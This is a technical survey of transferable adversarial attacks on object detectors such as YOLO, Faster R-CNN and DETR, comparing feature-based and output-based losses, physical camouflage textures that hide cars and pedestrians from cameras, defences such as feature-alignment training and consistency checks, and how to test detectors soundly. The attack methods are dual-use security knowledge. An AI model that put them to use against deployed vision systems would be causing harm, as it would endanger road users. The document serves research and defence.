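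*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports the same pattern across tasks. Its adversarial images transfer in both directions between models with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones, whether the models detect objects or outline them. The same explanation could apply to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), which attacks the attention mechanism in transformer-based detectors and reports better transfer between DETR and DINO than earlier attacks achieved. Both models in that test use ResNet-50, so the result does not show whether an attack on attention would transfer to a model with a different backbone.

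YOLOv3 is the strictest test of transfer among the sources in the OSFD experiment because no victim shares its Darknet-53 backbone, although YOLOX uses a later variant. With YOLOv3 as the source, every feature attack beats TOG on average. This supports using feature objectives when the source is YOLOv3, but the result comes from only one set of YOLOv3 weights, and the results from Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are a reason not to extend it to YOLO11 or YOLO26.

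### How much the transformations contribute

With Faster R-CNN as the source, removing OSFD's transformations raised the average victim score from 3.9 to 19.5. YOLOX's score rose from 14.4 to 50.1 and YOLOv3's from 4.9 to 30.2, but that of FCOS, whose backbone is related to the source's, rose only from 0.1 to 2.9. The transformations therefore matter most when the source and victim have different backbones, which is also when attacks are hardest to transfer.

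No single transformation accounts for this. Removing only the rotation raised the average to 6.2, removing only the resizing to 4.8, and removing only the blur to 4.6. These increases add up to 3.9 points, compared with 15.6 when all three are removed, so each transformation can largely substitute for the others.

OSFD's 19.5 is worse than TOG's 13.0, but the comparison is unfair to OSFD because TOG still had DIM. Grouping the published averages from Faster R-CNN by loss and transformation shows which comparisons are possible.

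| Loss | No transformation | DIM | OSFD's transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | Not reported | 13.0 | Not reported |
| NRDM | Not reported | 14.7 | Not reported |
| OSFD | 19.5 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

Replacing TOG's loss with OSFD's lowers the average by 7.2 points when both use DIM, and adding DIM to OSFD's loss lowers it by 13.7 points. In this case, the transformation helps more than the change of loss. The missing cells would show whether TOG gains as much from OSFD's transformations as OSFD does. If it does, the losses account for less of the difference between the two complete attacks than the first table suggests.

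### Moving the boxes with the image

Output attacks on detectors may gain less from transformations because attackers have applied them incorrectly. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, point out that these transformations come from image classification, where rotating a picture of a dog doesn't change its label. A detector's labels also include positions. If the attacker moves the image but not the boxes, the loss compares each prediction with the wrong part of the scene.

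The error can reverse the attack. Suppose a transformation moves a car from the left of the image to the right, and YOLOv3 detects it there with an objectness of $C = 0.9$. If the box moves too, the objectness loss at the car is $-\log C$, and its derivative with respect to the logit is $C - 1 = -0.1$. Raising the loss then lowers the score, as the attacker wants. If the box stays on the left, the car counts as background and the loss becomes $-\log(1-C)$, whose derivative is $C = 0.9$. Raising the loss then makes the detector more confident about the car, and the gradient is nine times as large in magnitude.

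Liang and Pun correct this by applying the same spatial change $T_s$ to the labels as to the image, so that each step follows

$$\nabla_x\, L_{det}\big(T(x+\delta),\; T_s(y)\big)$$

averaged over several random transformations $T$. If a transformation cuts the picture into blocks and shuffles them, a block boundary may run through an object, and the attacker splits its box accordingly. The attack has no feature term.

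They tested four existing attacks on 5,000 COCO images with a perturbation budget of 10/255 and ten steps. DEM makes mild spatial changes, SIA combines many transformations, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks, and I-C adds noise, shuffles blocks and resizes. The table gives the results with the small YOLOv5 model as the source. The averages cover ten detectors, including the source.

| Attack | Average, boxes fixed | Average, boxes moved | YOLOv12 (large), boxes fixed | YOLOv12 (large), boxes moved |
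|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 40.15 | 40.15 | 50.85 | 50.85 |
| DEM | 10.82 | 3.85 | 15.93 | 6.90 |
| SIA | 12.18 | 2.85 | 16.11 | 3.10 |
| BSR | 21.08 | 5.60 | 26.60 | 7.33 |
| I-C | 27.16 | 4.81 | 33.39 | 5.48 |

Moving the boxes cuts the average score by a factor of 2.8 to 5.6. Replacing TOG with OSFD under DIM cuts the victims' average by a factor of 1.4 to 4.2, depending on the source. The two experiments use different images, budgets and numbers of steps, so these ratios can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that correcting an output attack can lower scores about as much as switching to the best feature loss that Ding and colleagues tested.

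This matters for the OSFD results because Ding and colleagues do not say whether TOG's boxes moved when DIM resized and padded the image. TOG lowered each source model to 0.6 or less, but this is weak evidence that the boxes were placed correctly, because an attack with misplaced boxes can succeed almost completely on its source and still transfer much less well than it should. With fixed boxes, DEM lowered its source to 2.04 but left YOLOv3 at 10.55. With moved boxes, it lowered the source to 0.08 and YOLOv3 to 2.85.

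Feature losses have a similar problem, which may explain part of OSFD's lead over NRDM. In the earlier example, one channel has clean features $(0, 1, 4, 4, 4, 1, 0)$, and a transformation moves the object one cell to the right. NRDM compares the moved features with the unmoved ones, so its gradient is $(0, -2, -6, 0, 0, 6, 2)$, which strengthens one side of the object as much as it weakens the other. OSFD's gradient is $(0, -6, -22, -16, -16, 2, 2)$, which still suppresses most of the object because the tripled clean features exceed the moved features almost everywhere they overlap. NRDM might do better if the attacker moved the clean features too.

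Liang and Pun discuss OSFD but do not test it or any other feature attack. They note that OSFD's rotation and resizing are small, while the attacks they studied rely on larger changes. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs TOG, NRDM and OSFD with the same transformations, moving the boxes and clean features where the loss requires it. Such an experiment would separate the two explanations.

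### Camouflage from YOLOv3

MFA, the attack that multiplies features by the gradient of the detection score, has the largest reported advantage against newer YOLO detectors. Chen and colleagues trained its car texture on YOLOv3, using 12,500 images from a driving simulator, and tested it on 3,000 others. They compared it with FCA (2022), which covers the whole car and lowers the detector's outputs, and with DAS (Dual Attention Suppression, 2021), which suppresses a map of the regions the network attends to.

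The table gives success rates in per cent, counted the same way as in MFA's layer tests. The averages for the eight detectors outside the YOLO family are calculated from each detector's published rates.

| Attack | YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 | Eight other detectors | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA (outputs) | 75.30 | 72.29 | 75.5 | 75.19 |
| DAS (attention) | 46.19 | 51.36 | 78.4 | 72.45 |
| MFA (features) | 95.99 | 89.96 | 91.4 | 91.7 |

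MFA succeeds more often than FCA and DAS on each of the ten detectors. Chen and colleagues take its lead over FCA as evidence that attacks on intermediate features transfer better than attacks on outputs. DAS complicates this interpretation because it also attacks intermediate features, yet it does far worse than FCA on the two YOLO detectors. On the other eight, DAS has a higher average success rate than FCA but beats it on only four.

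MFA also depends on the source's outputs more than its name suggests. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the detection score $P$ with respect to feature $\phi_k$. If the attacker treats $g_k$ as a fixed weight during each step, as its role in the loss implies, the derivative of one term of MFA's loss is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \phi_k}\,|g_k\,\phi_k| = g_k\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_k\,\phi_k)$$

An ordinary output attack that lowers $P$ has the derivative $g_k$. MFA's derivative is identical for every feature whose product $g_k\phi_k$ is positive and opposite for the rest. For example, suppose two features have values of 3 and 2 and gradients of 0.2 and −0.1. Lowering $P$ pushes the first down with strength 0.2 and the second up with strength 0.1, while MFA pushes both down with those same strengths. If MFA attacked a single layer and every feature in it supported the detection, its feature loss would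 give the same gradient as an attack on $P$.

MFA therefore keeps the source head's gradient but reverses the sign of part of it. Its success may show that reversing those signs or combining several layers helps, but it does not support the usual argument for feature attacks, which is that an attacker should leave the head out.

The choice of score also affects the results, so a single output attack does not represent all output attacks well. With objectness alone as $P$, MFA's average success fell from 91.7% to 84.64%, a drop of about 7 points and almost half of its 16.5-point lead over FCA. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* similarly found that transfer from YOLOv3 improved when its output loss combined box overlap with a confidence score, but not when it used overlap alone.

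### Rendering, coverage and ensembles

Chen and colleagues also changed how the textured car appears in the training pictures. In FCA's pipeline, the rendered car does not quite fit over the car in the photograph, which leaves a black edge along the top and cuts off part of the bottom. For MFA, they scaled and shifted the rendered car to match the outline and softened its border. A texture trained on cleaner pictures may work better whatever its loss. They do not report FCA with the corrected rendering or MFA with the old one, so part of MFA's lead could come from the rendering change.

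They also rebuilt DAS, which normally paints only part of the car, with full coverage so that every method had the same area to work with. This makes the comparison of losses fairer, but the published settings for DAS suited a smaller area, and its designers also wanted the pattern to look natural to people. Its low rates on YOLOv5 and YOLOv7 may reflect these choices as well as its use of attention.

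MFA's advantage held up in a small physical test. Chen and colleagues stuck printed textures onto a 1:32 model car and took 144 photographs from different distances and angles. Averaged over the ten detectors, the share of correct detections was 96.88% for the plain car, 53.89% with DAS, 50.56% with FCA and 32.78% with MFA. On YOLOv5 it was 48.61% with FCA and 34.72% with MFA, a difference of 20 photographs. The test confirms that MFA's texture works outside the simulator, but the textures came from the same training runs, so we cannot use the results to separate the effect of the loss from that of the rendering.

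Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* that neither output losses nor feature losses are enough alone, because output attacks fit the source model's decision boundaries too closely and feature attacks lack guidance about the detector's final predictions. Their car camouflage lowers the outputs and flattens the features of several source models at once. *TransRPN*, by contrast, found that adding an output loss to a feature loss weakened transfer every time, so whether combining them helps probably depends on the attack.

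Comparing the complete method of Liu and colleagues with FCA or DAS would not isolate the feature loss, because the method also chooses source models by how similar their gradients are and changes how it combines those gradients. Liu and colleagues include two reduced versions that are better suited to this, one that keeps only the detection loss and one that uses YOLOv3 as the only source, as FCA and DAS do. MFA has no equivalent of the first version, which would be an attack that lowers $P$ directly with the same renderer and training images.

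### AdvSerial's "feature suppression"

A paper can describe its attack in terms of features and still use an ordinary output loss. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, design a clothing texture that hides pedestrians from cameras mounted high above a road. They say that the method explicitly suppresses features specific to people. Its training objective, however, is

$$L = 0.5\,L_{det} + 0.5\,L_{serial} + 0.1\,L_{tv}$$

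and none of the three terms contains a feature map. $L_{det}$ is the detector's confidence in the box that best overlaps the person. $L_{tv}$ keeps the texture smooth. $L_{serial}$ penalises detections across a sequence of video frames, using the objectness score $O_t$ in frame $t$. It first turns each score into a measure of success,

$$S_t = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\tau - O_t)\big)$$

which is near 1 when the score is well below the detection threshold $\tau$ and near 0 when it is well above. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply $S_t$ changes around the threshold. The loss is 1 minus a weighted average of $S_t$, and a frame's weight grows with the number of frames in a row in which the attack has just succeeded. With a growth rate of 1 and no decay over time, a frame that follows three complete successes has a weight of 4, and one that follows a failure has a weight of 1. Being detected after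 a long run of success therefore costs the attack more.

Huang and colleagues did examine features once the texture was finished. They compared 525 photographs of people wearing it with 525 of people without it, and found that YOLOv5's features just before the head had shifted. On YOLOv2, the average size of the features was 3.207 with AdvSerial and 3.627 with AdvReal, an earlier attack from the same group. But a detector's predictions depend on the image only through these features, so if its confidence in the person falls while its weights stay fixed, the features must have changed, whichever loss the attacker used. The measurements describe how the attack works inside the detector, but they are not evidence that a feature objective improves transfer.

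The ablation does not test a feature objective either. It adds three components to a baseline on YOLOv5n. These are a method for joining repeated tiles of the texture without visible seams, varied body poses, and the serial loss. The baseline succeeds in 82.75% of cases, the serial loss alone raises this to 85.41%, and all three components together reach 89.85%. Each figure is an average of three training runs, which is more careful than most of these papers are. All of the results are white-box, so they do not show what improves transfer.

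AdvSerial's transfer results belong with those of the other output attacks. The texture trained on YOLOv5 succeeds in 87.05% of cases on YOLOv2, close to the 89.71% that Huang and colleagues report for the texture trained on YOLOv2. This is a strong result for an output loss, but YOLOv2 is an old and small network. The YOLOv2 texture works less well on newer detectors. With that texture, YOLOv8n finds 63.81% of the people, YOLOv10n finds 67.05% and YOLOv12n finds 92.38%. YOLOv12n finds 92.57% with AdvReal, so AdvSerial has almost no advantage on the newest of the three.

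The differences in results between AdvSerial and earlier attacks also have several causes. Huang and colleagues used the patches that the original groups released, which avoids reimplementation errors. But most of those patches were designed for people seen from the front, while AdvSerial was trained on rendered people and roadside backgrounds similar to the test images, which must account for part of its lead.

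Transfer outside the YOLO family is uncertain because two of the paper's results disagree. Its transfer matrix gives YOLO-trained textures a success rate of 3.81% to 29.90% on Faster R-CNN. A separate table reports 76.62% to 79.24% for the YOLOv2 texture on Faster R-CNN when a correct box needs an overlap of 0.1 to 0.5. The paper does not explain the difference, and the overlap threshold cannot account for it at these settings. Stricter thresholds, however, can greatly inflate success rates. At a threshold of 0.9, plain white clothing counts as a successful attack on YOLOv2 in 98.86% of cases, because the detector rarely draws a box that exact.

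## Testing and hardening detectors against feature attacks

Feature-alignment training defends a detector by adjusting its weights until an attacked image produces nearly the same features as its clean original.

### Aligning features during training

The method builds on adversarial training, which attacks each training image and then trains the detector to find the objects anyway. Xu, Huang and Pan (2020), in *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, added two feature terms. Let $\bar\phi(x)$ be the backbone's last feature map averaged over all its cells, which leaves one number per channel. Let $\bar\phi^{T}(x)$ be the same average from a teacher, a version of the detector trained only on clean images. Training lowers

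$$\tfrac12 L_{det}(x+\delta,y)+\tfrac12 L_{det}(x,y)+\beta\big[1-\cos(\bar\phi(x+\delta),\bar\phi^{T}(x))\big]+\beta\big[1-\cos(\bar\phi(x+\delta),\bar\phi(x))\big]$$

where cos is cosine similarity and $\beta$ is 10 for YOLOv3. The first feature term pulls the attacked image's features towards the teacher's, and the second pulls them towards the detector's own features for the clean image. The perturbation $\delta$ comes from one to three steps of an ordinary attack on the detection loss.

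The table gives YOLOv3's mAP on PASCAL VOC. The attacked scores are averages over attacks of 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

| Training | Clean, one-step training | Attacked, one-step training | Clean, three-step training | Attacked, three-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 72.4 | 20.1 | 60.4 | 20.1 |
| With the teacher's features | 73.9 | 21.7 | 67.2 | 24.0 |
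| With its own clean features | 73.0 | 18.9 | 65.3 | 22.3 |
| With both | 74.5 | 21.7 | 67.7 | 24.1 |

The teacher accounts for nearly all of the benefit, which is larger on clean images than on attacked ones. On COCO, ordinary training gave scores of 54.5 on clean images and 6.5 on attacked ones, adversarial training gave 49.0 and 8.9, and adding both feature terms gave 51.0 and 12.0. Alignment therefore recovers some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, but the detector still loses about three quarters of its score under attack.

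Even these scores under attack may be too high. The test attack's step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, so a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient never changes sign. The average also includes the one-step attack, which is usually the weakest.

All the test attacks use the detection loss, so the results don't show whether alignment protects against feature attacks. The feature terms may not provide this protection, because averaging over cells discards position and cosine similarity ignores scale. OSFD begins by pushing each feature towards zero in proportion to its size. This is close to a pure change of scale, so any resistance to it would have to come from the detection-loss terms.

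*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Chu and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, argues that the two feature terms can conflict. For example, a feature might be 4 in the teacher and 3 in the detector being trained, both on the clean image, and 2 in that detector on the attacked image. One term pulls the 2 towards 4, and the other pulls it towards 3, which shifts as the detector's weights change. The new method, UDFA, adds a third term that pulls the 3 towards 4, so the two targets converge. It also compares whole feature maps at several scales, averaging objects and background separately so that a large background doesn't outweigh a small object.

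On PASCAL VOC, UDFA raised one detector's clean score 2.2 points above its teacher's. It scored 1.6 points higher than the best earlier form of adversarial training on clean images, but only 0.5 points higher under attack. The experiments cover Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector GFL, but no YOLO model. The attacks again use the detection loss.

Another defence limits how far any perturbation can move the features. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, rebuild the SSD detector from layers that never enlarge a change in their input, apart from one pooling layer and the box-prediction head. Up to that pooling layer,

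$$\|\phi_l(x+\delta)-\phi_l(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

whichever loss the attacker used. The limit is loose for the attacks in earlier sections, though. Changing every value of a 300 × 300 colour image by 8/255 gives $\|\delta\|_2 \approx 16.3$, whereas the example images in the LipSSD paper use a budget of 2.

With adversarial training added, LipSSD scored up to 15 points higher than an adversarially trained SSD on attacks that neither had trained on. These attacks were also all output attacks. Lébé and colleagues chose SSD partly because the CSP and C2f blocks in YOLO models are harder to constrain.

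### The 2026 benchmark

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) tests four attacks. One of them, OSFD, is a feature attack, but none matches features to a target. EBAD and CAA use several source models to make detectors mislabel objects, and PhantomSponges is a universal pattern that creates false boxes.

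The seven detectors are YOLOv3, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN, FCOS, Mask R-CNN, DETR and DINO, all trained on COCO and tested on PASCAL VOC 2007. Images that OSFD computed on YOLOv3 removed 84.3% of YOLOX's mAP, while EBAD images from the same source, with a budget of 30 on the 0-to-255 scale, removed 12.1%. OSFD images from Mask R-CNN removed 40.2% of DINO's mAP, although Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to DINO, a recent transformer-based detector. Mask R-CNN and DINO both have Swin Transformer backbones, so backbone similarity probably matters here as it did in earlier tests.

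The benchmark has no common perturbation budget. Winter and colleagues run each attack at its published settings, then measure how much it changed the image. OSFD changes no pixel value by more than 7, while EBAD's limit is 10, 30 or 50 depending on the version. The researchers prefer to measure visible difference with LPIPS, on which OSFD scores 0.20 and the weakest version of EBAD scores 0.11. LPIPS compares images by their features in a neural network, so it may exaggerate the visibility of attacks designed to distort features.

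For the defence experiments, Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked PASCAL VOC images. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP, and the numbers after CAA and EBAD are their strength settings.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
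| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD 10 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on OSFD also protects well against the mislabelling attacks, except the strongest version of EBAD. Training on the mislabelling attacks protects less well against OSFD. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with strong EBAD images removes most of the remaining weakness against EBAD, raising the score against EBAD 50 from 53.5 to 64.8 with almost no loss elsewhere. On Faster R-CNN, the same mixture scored 65.8 against OSFD and 62.1 against EBAD 50, but its clean score was 74.3, compared with 80.4 after fine-tuning on clean images.

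These figures probably overstate the robustness of the hardened detectors. Winter and colleagues do not say that they recomputed the test attacks for the hardened weights, and two results suggest that they reused images made for the original weights. YOLOv3 trained on EBAD 50 scores higher on EBAD 10 images (70.0) than on clean images (68.7), which would be odd if the attack targeted its current weights. Fine-tuning on clean images also raised the score against EBAD 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. They attribute this to training on photographs more like the test set, but any change of weights could weaken an attack fitted to the old ones. If they did not recompute the images, the scores show only how well the detectors resist attacks transferred from the original weights, and an attacker with access to the hardened weights could do more damage.

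### What a test with only output attacks would miss

YOLOv3 hardened with EBAD 10 scores 75.4 on clean images and 70.1 under EBAD 10, so a developer who tests it only against that attack sees a loss of about 5 points. Under OSFD, the same detector scores 36.9, a loss of more than 38 points.

OSFD makes a larger overall change to the image than EBAD 10, which could explain part of this difference but not all of it. EBAD 30 changes the image more than OSFD does, both in total squared change and on LPIPS, yet the detector still scores 51.8 against it. Even EBAD 50, with an LPIPS of 0.62, leaves the score slightly higher than OSFD does. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of using features, because EBAD, unlike OSFD, only tries to change labels.

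A defence can also defeat one output loss without making the detector safer. Suppose the detector gives a car a logit of 2, and the developer multiplies all the final logits by 20. The car's logit becomes 40, and its confidence $C$ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point. The loss $-\log C$ is then saturated, so an attack that tries to raise it makes no progress. But any perturbation that would have moved the original logit from 2 to −1 now moves the scaled logit from 40 to −20, and the car still disappears. An attack on backbone features can still find that perturbation, as can an output attack that lowers the logit directly. A test therefore needs more than one output loss as well as a feature loss.

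### Disagreement between tasks

A system can also try to recognise attacked images instead of resisting them. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares the boxes from an object detector with the object outlines from an instance segmentation model. A box and an outline match if their overlap (IoU) is at least 0.5 and they have the same label. If $n$ pairs match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of $n/N_{det}$ and $n/N_{seg}$, where $N_{det}$ is the number of boxes and $N_{seg}$ is the number of outlines. With 10 boxes, 8 outlines and 6 matches, the score is about 0.67. The system flags an image if its score is below a chosen threshold.

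The study tested this check on driving scenes with 30 pairs of separately trained models, using detection-loss or segmentation-loss attacks of 40 steps with a budget of 16/255. Pairs with similar ResNet backbones and similar heads performed best, separating clean from attacked images with an AUC of 99.9% (the chance that a random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one). A shared backbone should weaken the check, because one perturbation can then disturb both models. The attacks did transfer within these pairs, but the two models made different mistakes, so their outputs still disagreed.

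That result may not hold for a feature-matching attack on a network whose two heads use the same feature map. If the attacker makes the map resemble one from an image of a street with a bus, both heads may detect the same nonexistent bus. The study's models have separate weights even when their backbones have the same design, and none of its attacks uses a feature objective.

The study includes an adaptive attack, which tries to fool both models while making their proposals agree. It lowered the detector's mAP from 29.8 to 1.2 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 2.7. The consistency score was 0.52, compared with 0.91 on clean images and at most 0.10 when the attack targeted only one model. The defence still reached an AUC of 0.95. But the mAP figures match those for a pair with different backbones, a RetinaNet with a PVT transformer and a Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50, so this result does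 not show how well the defence works when the backbones are alike.

The score is also insensitive to small, targeted changes. If both models detect ten cars and an attack removes one only from the detector's output, nine pairs still match and the score is about 0.95, above the clean average of 0.91. If the attack removes the car from both outputs, the score is a perfect 1. A system meant to protect individual pedestrians or cars would need to check each unmatched object, and it would still miss any that disappear from both outputs.

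### A sound robustness test

The tester should start with three detectors: the original, the hardened one, and a control fine-tuned on clean images for just as long. Reporting clean accuracy for all three shows how much the defence lowers it. The control shows how much of the apparent robustness comes from fine-tuning alone. In the benchmark, fine-tuning alone accounted for 26.7 points against EBAD 10.

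Next, the tester computes every attack on the hardened weights. *IPG* (2025) does this for patches by attacking the detector again after adversarial training. Testing the images made for the original detector is also useful. If they degrade detection more than the new ones, the new attack has missed stronger perturbations, and its result overstates robustness.

The output attacks should include separate attempts to remove objects, add false ones and change labels, as in the tests by Lébé and colleagues. The feature attacks should include one that distorts the clean features and one that matches a target, each run on both backbone and neck layers, because alignment at one layer may not protect another. All the attacks need the same pixel budget and suitable image transformations. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) recommend comparing transfer attacks on image classifiers at equal running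 time instead of equal numbers of steps. Running time would matter for detectors too, because OSFD took 44 seconds per image in the 2026 benchmark and EBAD took 17.

Tests must also let the attacker adapt to the defence. If the defence is a consistency check, the attack should reward agreement between the models. If it is feature alignment, the attack should try changes that the alignment loss ignores, such as shrinking all the features or moving them to other cells. The test should also resize images if the deployed system does. Winter and colleagues found that AFOG lowered DETR's mAP to 13.23 at the attack's image size, but only to 66.56 after they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions.

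Testers should keep some attacks and detectors out of tuning. *AdROD* (2026), a study of patches on driving scenes, compares two adversarially trained detectors under attacks on stop signs. Both had trained with a different type of patch from the one used in the attack, one on stop signs and the other on people. The detector trained on people did noticeably worse. Testers should also choose feature layers on one hardened detector and report results on others.

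Finally, the results should count missed, false and mislabelled objects separately. Winter and colleagues supplement mAP with two measures, but neither isolates one kind of error. The first is average precision with all classes merged, which falls for both missed and false objects. The second is the share of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly. If there are ten cars, this share is 50% whether the detector misses five or labels five as buses.

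The tester should also record which objects survive every attack. If 80% survive the output attack and 80% survive the feature attack, anywhere from 60% to 80% could survive both. An attacker who can choose between the two attacks for each object fails only on the objects that survive both.
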